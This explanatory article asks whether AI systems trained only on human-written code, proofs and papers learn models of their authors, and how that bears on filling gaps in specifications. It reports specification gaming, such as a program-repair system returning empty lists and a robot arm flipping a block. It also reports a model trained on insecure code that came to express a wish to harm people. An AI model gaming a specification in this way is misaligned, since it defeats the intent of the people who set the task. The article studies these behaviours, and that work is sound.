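# Do systems trained only on human-written code, proofs and papers learn models of the people who wrote them?

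## The problem: tasks with gaps, and data written by people

A domain-restricted system is an AI system that developers train and use in a single technical field, such as formal proofs, computer code or protein structures. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building such systems in the hope that one trained only on mathematics, for example, will know nothing about people and so be unable to deceive them. But people write the proofs and programs it would learn from, and they have reasons for what they write. Researchers disagree about whether a system learns those reasons from the text and, if it does, how it uses them. The disagreement matters because the knowledge of people that these proposals aim to exclude may also enable a system to do a badly described task properly.

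### Why specifications have gaps

A specification states a task formally, as a set of tests that a program must pass, a theorem to prove, or a reward, which is a number that a system receives for what it does. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers. The programmer writes a test that runs the routine on several lists and checks that no number in the output is greater than one that comes after it. Given [3, 1, 2], a routine that returns [1, 2, 3] passes. So does a routine that always returns the empty list, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by variation and selection, describes a program-repair system called GenProg that "fixed" a faulty sorting program this way.

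The obvious remedy is to add a second condition. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) requires a sorted array to be in non-decreasing order and also to preserve all the values of the original. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states the same requirement as a formula: for every list *l*, the output *f(l)* is sorted and is a permutation of *l*. This rules out a program that always returns the empty list. The definition of "permutation" must account for repeated numbers. Checking that the input and output contain the same elements is enough for lists without repeats, but it would accept [1, 3] as a permutation of [3, 1, 3]. Even the corrected formula doesn't limit running time. A routine that tries every arrangement until it finds a sorted one satisfies the formula, although twenty different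 numbers have more than two quintillion arrangements.

A gap is a difference between what a specification requires and what its writer meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines this precisely by comparing the set of input–output pairs that the user intends with the set that the formula admits. The formula is correct if the two sets are the same. It is too loose if it admits pairs the user did not intend, as the order-only test does, and too strict if it excludes pairs the user did intend. No program can check whether the sets match, because only the user knows which pairs are intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes the same point from software engineering, that only the person who wanted the program has the authority to decide whether its specification is right.

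Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rewards that designers write for AI systems to contracts between people, which economists and legal scholars have long regarded as routinely incomplete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it doesn't rule out rotten peas, which nobody means the buyer to pay for. People who write contracts fail to foresee some circumstances, decide that others aren't worth covering, and want some things that no court could verify. The programmer who wrote the sorting test may likewise have never thought of the empty list, or may have seen no point in guarding against something no colleague would do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* attributes GenProg's odd results to people writing tests with human coders in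 mind.

Gaps also appear where people have tried hard to avoid them. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents built on three different language models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The audit found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, and the researchers who built CLEVER reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 13 further entries, the English description allowed a valid reading that differed from the reference. Sosso and colleagues describe the references as tending to be too loose, for instance in leaving open what a function should do with invalid input, though not all 80 errors are of the empty-list kind. An earlier automatic check, which they cite, had flagged only 18 entries,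 16 of them for conditions that were too weak. One benchmark cannot give a general rate, but these were short functions, far simpler than most software, and their specifications were meant to be the standard of correctness.

The empty list reappears in an example from Lahiri, where the task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification requiring that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that no element occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result meets both conditions. Changing an "only if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to occur in the result.

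### Charitable reading and literal exploitation

A solver can respond to a gap with charitable reading or literal exploitation. Charitable reading means solving the task the writer meant where the specification allows something else, as when the solver returns [1, 2, 3] although [] would have passed. Literal exploitation means satisfying the specification in a way its writer would reject, as when the solver returns []. Literal exploitation is more commonly called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. They add that a slight error in a specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

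Both terms describe a result and leave the mechanism open. Some of GenProg's program variants returned nothing because it bred from variants in proportion to the tests they passed, not because it was defying anyone's wishes. Similarly, a solver that returns the full sorted list may have inferred nothing about the person who wrote the test.

People often fill gaps in their instructions without working out what the particular person who gave them was thinking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot will ignore it, because the reward does not cover vases. A person working under the same terms would walk around the vase, because she takes her contract to include an implied term about breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that she gets this term from her knowledge of what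 her community would punish, which they distinguish from knowledge of one individual's preferences. So charitable reading can rest on knowledge of people in general, or of conventions, as well as on knowledge of a particular author.

### How a system learns from human work

Language models are first pretrained on a large body of text, where an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word or symbol. Given the line `def sort_list(numbers):`, a model pretrained on code will tend to continue with a working sort, because that is what usually follows such a line. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or to earn rewards. Developers do some of this by continuing the prediction training on examples of instructions and good answers. They do much of the rest with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring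 procedure gives each a reward, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning does not need a pretrained model or any text. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, designers wanted a robotic arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead.

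Used as a reward, the order-only sorting test gives [1, 2, 3] and [] the same score, so the outcome depends heavily on what the solver tries first. A pretrained model starts with a strong leaning towards ordinary sorting routines, and reinforcement may simply strengthen it. A solver that starts from random programs has no such leaning, and it will probably find a program that returns an empty list long before it finds one that sorts. People's work has reached the pretrained solver through both the data and the test, and the other solver through the test alone. The test still carries a little information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observe that tasks as abstract as puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

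### Where purpose shows in the data

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) describes a program as having two readers, a machine that runs it and a person who works out what it means. The computer scientist Donald Knuth urged programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". Names and comments are for the person, since the machine would run the same program if every variable were called x1, x2 and so on. A file might contain a function called `sort_by_deadline`, a comment that reads "most urgent first", and a test called `test_keeps_duplicates` that expects [2, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 2]. A person reading it learns from the name what the function is for, from the comment why the order is ascending, and from the test that the programmer was worried about losing duplicates.

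Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, measured how much the names in a program reveal about its purpose. They replaced the names in working programs without changing what the programs did, then asked language models to summarise them. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as a game of Minesweeper; without them, it described updates to a grid, line by line. Across a set of such programs, the scores for GPT-4o's summaries, which it judged itself, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming-contest problems, where names tend to be single letters anyway, the scores fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, so the structure of an algorithm can reveal its purpose too. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that misleading names often bias models' outputs towards the meanings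 the names suggest. Both studies concern what the code is for, and a model could use names in this way without containing any information about the programmer's skill or beliefs.

In a proof, the mathematician's purpose shows in the choice of definitions and intermediate results. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes Gian-Carlo Rota's remark that theorems motivate definitions as much as definitions motivate theorems; a definition is good because of what one can prove with it. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming* gives a small example, again about sorting. It treats permutation as the smallest equivalence relation preserved by swapping two elements, which is convenient for verifying programs that move elements in pairs. Its first lemma states that permutations have equal length. This is obvious to a mathematician, but it lets an automatic prover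 infer that a valid position in one array is valid in the other. A reader could guess from these two choices that somebody meant to check swap-based sorting by machine.

A proof can also be correct without making its purpose clear. *Motivated proofs* (Morris, 2020) discusses George Pólya's example, a proof of Carleman's inequality. The inequality applies to any sequence of non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, …, not all zero, with a finite sum. It states that the geometric means of the first n numbers, added up over every n, come to less than e times the sum of the sequence. The proof begins by defining a second sequence with the rule c₁c₂…cₙ = (n+1)ⁿ. Each later step is easy to verify, but Pólya imagined a reader complaining that the new sequence "has no visible motive or purpose".

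The motive lies in a failed attempt that the proof leaves out. The natural tool is the inequality stating that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are close only when the numbers are nearly equal. The a's may be very unequal, and applying the inequality to them directly gives an infinite bound. Multiplying each a by a suitable c evens them out. A mathematician with the right background could reconstruct this from the finished text, but a beginner could not. Morris therefore makes motivation relative to the resources a reader brings, and the same presumably applies when the reader is a machine.

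Papers are the easiest case, since their writers usually state a purpose. Sosso and colleagues write in their abstract that they audited CLEVER to assess how far the abilities of theorem-proving agents extend to program verification, and how reliably existing benchmarks can measure them. A reader who knows this can predict much about the rest of the paper, such as which results will get the most space. Writers state their motives partly for reviewers, though, and may have others they don't mention.

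### The dilemma, and three questions inside it

A human model is any information inside a system that lets it predict what people want, believe or do. The term comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, who use it mainly for models of human preferences and of how people judge outcomes. An author model is a human model of whoever wrote a given text, covering their skill, beliefs and purpose. A system is human-blind if it has no human model, or too little of one to affect its behaviour.

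A system that knows about the people who wrote its training data may fill gaps well, because it can infer that whoever wrote the order-only test wanted a list sorted, but it is not human-blind. Without that knowledge it may be human-blind, but then it may have no reason to reject the empty list. Kumar and Garrabrant would like to see more work on systems without human models, partly because such systems would be worse at manipulating people. They concede, however, that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans.

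All this assumes that the system fills gaps by using a model of the author. Three questions about this assumption are easily confused, though they can have different answers. The first is whether the system has an author model at all. A model trained on code might contain information about whether a file's author was a beginner. A researcher could look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal state contains a given piece of information.

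Finding a model of the author in the system would not show whether the system uses it to fill gaps. The system might return [1, 2, 3] only because nearly every sorting routine in its data keeps all the elements. To find out, one would have to change the information about the author and see whether the output changes.

Even if a system relies on an author model, it might do as well without one if it had a fuller specification or a general rule against discarding input. To test this, researchers would have to build a system without the author model and see how it treats gaps.

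There are three views on these questions, although few writers defend any of them in full. The first is that training on human-written data produces author models, because writers' purposes and abilities help to predict what they write. The second is that a system can fill gaps sensibly without an author model, because the regularities of the field are enough. Lahiri comes close to the descriptive half of this view when he asserts, without testing it, that language models settle ambiguities by statistical pattern-matching, though he considers this a defect. The third is that a human-blind system is possible and worth building. Kumar and Garrabrant's position is a cautious form of this view, as is the "STEM AI" that Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The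 third view depends partly on the second, because if only an author model can fill gaps, a human-blind system is useful only for tasks whose specifications have no important gaps.

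## The view that human-written data brings author models with it

People's beliefs and aims affect what they write. A model that infers something about the writer from the first half of a document should therefore predict the second half better, so training on prediction ought to push it towards making such inferences. Andreas (2022) sets out this argument in detail in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The paper responds to the common objection that language models cannot learn why people write what they write, because they are trained only on text and not on the mental states behind it.

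Andreas replies with two claims. The first, which can be called the inference claim, is that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text they are predicting. The second, the control claim, is that these representations then help cause the models' output, much as a person's intentions help cause what she says. He attributes beliefs and goals to models only in the sense in which a robot's planning or mapping software has them, so neither claim implies that models are human-like.

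### From beliefs to words

The argument borrows an account of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief, on this account, concerns the current state of the world. A desire ranks the states the world might come to be in, and an intention is a plan for reaching a desired one. Andreas uses these to describe how a body of text comes about:

1. A population supplies an agent with beliefs *B* and desires *D*, with probability p(B, D).
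2. The agent forms an intention *I* to communicate something, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The agent puts the intention into words, producing an utterance *U* with probability p(U | I).

A programmer might believe that two players can have the same score, want the median score, intend to write a function that puts all the scores in order, and then write it. The training data contains only the function. Its probability is a sum over everything that could have led to it:

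p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D), summed over all B, D and I.

A language model is a smoothed estimate of the left-hand side. The quantities on the right are latent variables, which are absent from the data but help to predict it. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Continuing it takes only grammar and some general knowledge. But if the next word is "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who thought rutabagas were sentient would believe, even though hardly anyone in the training data thinks so.

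The model narrows down who could be writing with each new word rather than choosing an author before it starts. Later words have to fit the authors who are still possible.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, restate the argument for current AI assistants and credit it to Andreas among others. In their main example, a woman named Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself. They argue that continuing the story requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and also of the story's implicit author. In their technical examples, continuing a worked multiplication requires the algorithm for multiplying, and continuing a chess game requires the rules of chess. Neither obviously requires a model of a person, though some models trained on chess games do estimate the players' skill. How well the argument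 applies to a domain-restricted system depends on how much of the variation in its data comes from the authors rather than the subject.

### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to show the mechanism. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. There are equal numbers of each type, and each article has a single author, who lists propositions he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. The articles did not state who had written them.

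He then had the network write its own articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Almost two thirds of the articles therefore drew all ten propositions from one set. If the network had learned only which propositions are common in the encyclopedia as a whole, about one article in 500 would have done so, assuming the two sets are equally large and do not overlap.

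Andreas also trained a linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token (a token is the unit of text the network reads at each step). On articles the probe had not seen, it identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, which is probably close to the best possible. If each token is one proposition and the sets are as above, one O-type author in sixteen will happen to begin with five propositions from the same side, so even a perfect probe would be wrong about 2% of the time.

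The probe tests only the inference claim. To test the control claim, Andreas averaged the network's internal states over A-type articles and had the network generate text starting from that average. The text was A-type 89% of the time and O-type otherwise. The network as a whole has no consistent account of its toy world, and successive articles contradict one another, but it will write like an A-type author when started from the right state.

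The result is clean partly because the author's type is the only pattern in the encyclopedia. A network has to find and use it to predict well. Code also has syntax, algorithms and library conventions, and a model can predict much of a file from those. The encyclopedia's authors also have beliefs but no purposes. They list what they think is true, and nobody asks the network to do anything for them.

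### Evidence from ordinary text

Real data gives messier results. The closest case to a domain-restricted system, which Andreas cites, is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on only the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network had learned something about the reviewers from a narrow body of text, and what it learned affected its output. But a reviewer's attitude is a small thing to learn, and it is most of the content of a product review.

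A case about beliefs is harder to interpret. Researchers gave pretrained language models descriptions of simple laboratory procedures and text adventures, and linear probes recovered the state of the objects described with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this representation as a belief. But any writer's next instruction would depend on whether the beaker is empty, so the model may be tracking the beaker rather than anyone's beliefs about it. He allows that the results might yet have a purely syntactic explanation.

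For desires, he uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included truthful answers to some unrelated questions, and fell to under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts bearing on the questions, so they must have changed which of its possible answers the model gave.

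In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the internal states of a model called Alpaca as it read a question, to predict whether its answer would be truthful before it had written any of it. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure on which 100% is perfect, which was better than chance but not by a wide margin. Training Alpaca on truthful answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training it on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't raise truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model represents a truthful type of author and that training on truthful answers selects it. They leave open whether this type is defined by truth or by superficial features that go with it, such as answering "No", which is often correct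 in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

Joshi and colleagues' other experiment is more informative about technical data. They trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that had supposedly written it. Each operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, two agents were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each agent was right about a different group of operators. They then trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the agents fell into reliable and unreliable groups.

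So a model can learn something general about agents from their equations alone, provided that the trait shows up throughout an agent's work. A programmer's skill may well meet this condition, if people who handle errors carefully also tend to choose clear names. A particular purpose, such as wanting a median, shows up in one file but may be absent from the next. Because the agents in this experiment were invented, we can't infer from it how strongly real programmers' traits go together.

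### A Bayesian reading of the sorting test

The argument from prediction can be applied to the test from the sorting example, which checks only that the output is in order. Suppose the programmer named the function `sort_scores` and added the comment "for the median". The comment doesn't mention repeated scores, but they affect the median. The median of [2, 2, 2, 9] is 2, but if the function drops the repeats, leaving [2, 9], the median becomes 5.5.

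This example starts with a million hypothetical programmers who have written this order-only test. Some want every score in order, some want each different score listed once, and a few want only a placeholder that passes the test while they work on something else. All the numbers are invented, and the percentages in brackets show how much of each group remains after each cue.

| What the programmer wants | Number | Use the name `sort_scores` | Also write "for the median" | Final share |
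|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score, in order | 600,000 | 24,000 (4%) | 1,200 (5%) | 98.6% |
| Each different score once, in order | 350,000 | 7,000 (2%) | 7 (0.1%) | 0.6% |
| A placeholder that passes | 50,000 | 1,000 (2%) | 10 (1%) | 0.8% |

Before considering the name or the comment, the probability that the programmer wants every score is 60%. The name raises it to 75%, because 24,000 of the 32,000 programmers who use that name want every score. The comment raises it to 98.6%, mostly because a programmer who wants repeats removed has little reason to mention a median.

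To predict the code that comes next, a model averages over the possible authors, giving each the weight that the cues have left:

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(author | text so far) · p(next | author, text so far).

If half the programmers who want a placeholder return the empty list and nobody else does, the probability of the empty list is 2.5% before the cues and about 0.4% after them. The model avoids literal exploitation without a rule against it, because hardly anyone who writes such a file would return an empty list. The model would favour the empty list, by the same reasoning, if the comment were "stub, just get the test to pass". Returning it would then be a charitable reading, since it is what the programmer wants.

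Marks and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain a result from post-training. Researchers trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On their account, insecure code in answer to an innocent request is evidence that a malicious or incompetent character wrote it, and the training makes the model more like such a character. Training on the same code no longer had this effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code. An obliging programmer would write insecure code if asked, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

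This suggests that models infer character from code. But these models had also trained on a lot of ordinary prose before the insecure code, and that prose could have taught them what malicious people are like. A model trained only on code might learn that insecure files resemble one another without connecting them to malice.

### Shah's argument from bits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, using a different argument that applies whatever the training data is. He argues that a system could behave in a very large number of ways, few of which people want. Each bit of information about the wanted behaviour halves the number that remain, so ten bits reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. A general instruction to prefer plans with little impact on the world provides relatively few bits. Shah thinks the most useful systems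 will be those that get the most bits about what people want, interpret them correctly, and act reasonably where they are still unsure.

But Shah argues that a system with a good idea of what people want already understands people very well, so it has a human model, even if the model is implicit and nobody set out to build it. A system without a human model has to work with fewer bits of information, and Shah expects this to limit how useful the system can be.

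It isn't clear that all these bits have to be about people. Choosing one arrangement of twenty different numbers out of more than two quintillion takes about 61 bits. The instruction to put them in non-decreasing order supplies all 61, and a routine that follows it needs no information about people. The uncertainty the instruction leaves may be small by comparison. With the invented numbers above, the uncertainty about which of three things the programmer wants is about 1.2 bits, and the name and comment reduce it to about 0.1.

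One could reply that even the rule "keep repeated values when sorting" lets a system predict something that people want, so it counts as a human model in the broad sense. Shah's conclusion is then hard to deny, but the human model it guarantees might contain far too little to help a system deceive anyone. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah suggested treating human modelling as a matter of degree that depends mainly on the task. He accepted that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that superhuman scientific work is possible without human models in some cases. He would still bet against doing scientific reasoning in general that way, because learning to reason from people seems so much easier. The argument is therefore strongest for broad tasks, where people leave much of what matters unstated.

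### Does charitable reading depend on the author model?

Andreas claims that models infer things about authors and that these inferences affect the output. He doesn't claim that a model without these inferences would fill gaps badly, and his evidence wouldn't show that it would.

A model may also fail to use information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had to act in small grid worlds described in text. The models often contained task-relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected. The study concerned beliefs about a grid rather than an author, and Okcu and colleagues say their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

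An intervention like the one on the encyclopedia network can show that a model uses information about the author, but not that it needs that information. The arithmetic in the table above would be the same if the rows stood for types of file instead of types of programmer. A model might have learned only that sorting code near the word "median" keeps repeated values, without learning anything about the programmer. Explanations with and without an author model make different predictions only where knowing about the person adds information beyond the patterns in the code.

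Predicting what an author will write is also different from doing what the author wants. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) applies the belief-desire-intention account to statements about the world and finds that people's statements match the facts only if their beliefs match the facts and their intentions match their beliefs. Similarly, a beginner may want to keep repeated scores but write a routine that loses them. A pretrained model that correctly infers that the author is a beginner should predict the faulty routine, and a better author model would make it assign that routine a higher probability. To read the code charitably, the model has to infer the beginner's purpose and pursue it with more skill than the beginner has. Post-training may teach it to do this, but the argument from prediction doesn't show that it will.

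Andreas acknowledges that the models of 2022 fell well short even of good prediction. He opens with an example in which GPT-3 continues a story about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then writes two sentences later that the mother "always made it for me when I was a child". No author with coherent beliefs would write this. He gives several reasons for such failures. A model that learns latent variables without labels often settles on the wrong ones, and he suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. A person's full set of beliefs and desires would not fit into the few thousand words of context that models then had. Working out how to reach a goal can also require a branching search of any length, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each word. The experiments he surveys, all in English, show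 "narrow slices" of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks. He also notes that programs generate some text automatically, with no communicative intention behind it, and bodies of code contain a good deal of such text.

If charitable reading does depend on author models, a system without them needs something else in their place. If it can't infer that the scores are for a median, somebody has to tell it to keep the repeats, or its data has to contain enough similar functions that keep them. For sorting, the instruction takes one more line in the specification. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system designing a transit network for a new city. Nobody could write down everything that the residents would mind, and there aren't enough nearly identical cities for a system to learn it from examples.

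## The view that sensible gap-filling needs no model of an author

A system that keeps duplicate scores when it sorts a list may have inferred that the programmer wanted them kept, but three other explanations don't require that inference. The intended solution may be common in the training data (the system may have seen thousands of sorting routines that keep duplicates), post-training may have rewarded it, or it may be simpler than the alternatives. All three may contribute to a real system's behaviour.

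### Copying common solutions

People almost never answer a sorting task with an empty list. A model that reproduces common solutions will therefore almost never return one, even if it has no representation of what anyone wants.

The invented numbers from the sorting example show how far this view holds. Suppose the model has only the million programmers' files and counts what the code in them does, without considering what the programmers might want. Assume that the programmers who want every score kept and those who want repeats removed all write code that does what they want. Of those who want a placeholder, half return the empty list and the rest return some other fixed list, such as [0].

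| What the code does | All files | Files with the name `sort_scores` | Files that also say "for the median" | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every score | 600,000 | 24,000 | 1,200 | 98.6% |
| Drops repeats | 350,000 | 7,000 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Returns the empty list | 25,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Returns another fixed list | 25,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.4% |

The share of empty lists falls from 2.5% to 0.4%, the same result as reasoning about the programmer gave. The two methods have to agree because counting files gives the average over possible authors directly, without separating them.

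Counting stops working when too few files match. Just 1,217 of the million have both the name and the comment, and a third cue might leave none. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) estimates how much text is needed for a related problem, using raw counts to tell whether one sentence implies another. It takes about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. So a model has to generalise from files that only partly resemble the new one. It could do this by subject, having learned that code for medians keeps repeats, or by the kind of person who seems to be writing, and only the second requires an author model.

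Even behaviour that looks like reasoning about a user can come from a fixed preference among programs. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, studied systems that guess a program from a user's examples. Suppose a user types 01 as an example of a pattern. The string fits both "some zeros, then exactly one 1" and "some zeros, then any number of 1s, including none". A literal system treats the two as equally likely. A system that reasons about the user can favour the narrower pattern, because someone with the broader one in mind might have typed 00 to show that the 1s are optional. In a small example with four patterns and four strings, this reasoning raises the probability of the narrower pattern from 50% to 74%.

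Pu and colleagues proved that when the user gives only one example, a single ranked list of programs reproduces this reasoning's order of preference. The system discards the programs that don't fit the example and picks the highest-ranked one left. The same list works whichever string the user types, and in the small example it puts the broadest pattern last. With several examples, the right order of two programs can depend on which examples the user gave, so a list is only an approximation. The researchers replayed sessions in which people had chosen examples for a system that used this reasoning. In one domain the best list found the intended program 87% of the time, against 92% for full reasoning and 15% for a literal system. In another the figures were 68%, 82% and 13%.

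The lists came from simulations of a user who picks informative examples, so the reasoning about users happened in advance. Such a list contains a little information about how people choose examples, but it isn't an author model, because it is the same for every user and can't adjust to one who chooses carelessly. Other systems get their rankings from existing code, so those rankings again depend on frequency.

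### Rewarding what users meant

Developers often post-train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that this feedback adds a signal that raw text lacks, about whether communication succeeded. If raters see one routine that sorts a list and another that empties it, they will prefer the first, and training will make similar answers more likely. After enough comparisons, the model may habitually preserve users' data, whoever the user is.

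This could explain how an assistant learns to write better code than the beginner it is helping, which the argument from prediction does not explain. But the reward depends on the answer, and the model could reach the same answer by habit or by inferring what the user wants. Inference would get more reward where users make the same request for different reasons. Some information about intent also comes from pretraining. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell with 99% accuracy, from the internal states of two pretrained models, whether someone sharing a project wanted praise or criticism.

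The source of the reward matters for a domain-restricted system. An automatic check that only tests whether the output is in order gives full marks to a sorting routine that returns an empty list. Human raters would reject that routine, but only because they know what people want from sorting, and the system would learn some of that knowledge from their ratings.

### Preferring simple programs

Suppose the specification is a hundred pairs of inputs and outputs, such as the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3]. A program could pass by storing all hundred answers and looking them up, or by sorting each input. The sorting program is shorter and is also what the writer meant, so a preference for short programs selects the intended one without any information about the writer.

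With the order-only test, the same preference leads to `return []`, which is shorter than any sorting routine. Simplicity favours the intended answer when the unintended ones need many special cases, but not when a trivial answer literally meets the requirements. Examples don't always prevent this. If a user gives 123-7890 as an example of the strings a pattern should match, a pattern that matches every string is simple and technically correct. Pu and colleagues use this case to show why a system needs to consider what the user meant.

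Designers can add rules against trivial answers. Some systems penalise programs that contain fixed values. That penalty would apply to `return []` but not to `return [max(numbers)]`, which returns only the largest number and passes the order-only test on any non-empty list. Someone who knows what sorting is for has to notice this and add another rule.

The shortest program may also differ from the one a neural network learns most easily. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model to write programs for a robot on a grid. Each task showed five grids before and after the program ran. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every task with the same program, which consisted of nine instructions to pick up a marker. By the end of training, it solved 92.4% of new tasks.

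The 500,000 training programs were random, so the model could not have learned anyone's purpose from them. The result shows that a system can learn to write programs without human authors in its data, but not that such a system fills gaps well, because a program counted as correct if it worked on the five pairs given, even if it would have failed on a sixth.

### Does text give access to intent?

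If Bender and Koller (2020) are right in *Climbing towards NLU*, a model trained only on text cannot learn author models at all. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and those intents concern things outside language. The training data contains only the expressions, so on their account no amount of text is enough for a system to learn the relation.

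Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate him. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argue that memorising more replies wouldn't solve the problem, because people keep forming new intents.

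As the frequency explanation describes, the octopus responds acceptably in familiar situations without a model of either person, but it fails in a new one. Bender and Koller's argument therefore gives only limited support to the view that frequency alone is enough to fill gaps.

They make a similar argument about code, taking a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no data from running it, could not execute a program. They concede that this code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, but say that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them.

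Jin and Rinard's model is evidence against that last claim, since it learned to use input–output examples through next-token prediction alone. Probes could also recover facts about the robot, such as its position, at intermediate steps that the training text never showed. The strongest probe scored 82%. To check whether the probes were working out these facts themselves, the researchers changed what the instructions meant and trained new probes to recover the altered steps. The score fell to 76% when every instruction had a new meaning, but only to 81% when left and right turns were swapped, so the strongest probe may have been working out some of the facts itself. In any case, knowing what a program does is different from knowing what its writer wanted. A reader can see that `return []` returns an empty list without knowing why someone wrote it.

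One reply is Andreas's argument that a model can infer intent itself as a hidden cause of the text. Merrill and colleagues prove a related result about what sentences mean. In one case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Anyone who says "John has at least two cats" also believes that he has at least one, so they are as likely to say that next as to repeat themselves. This doesn't hold in the opposite order, because some people who say "at least one" believe he has exactly one. A model with perfect probabilities would therefore reveal which sentence implies the other, even though it had seen only text. The proof also covers speakers who balance being informative against being brief. However, it assumes the speakers' goals in order to recover the meanings of sentences, and doesn't show that a model would learn those goals.

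Cheng and Cotterell turn the dispute into a question of how much a text reveals. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words and C the context, including the situation. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is what the context would add to the words. Together they limit how often any system that sees only the words can recover the meaning. In the sorting example, a system that sees only the test can correctly guess what the programmer wanted at most 60% of the time, however much it is trained. Also seeing the name and comment raises the limit to 98.6%.

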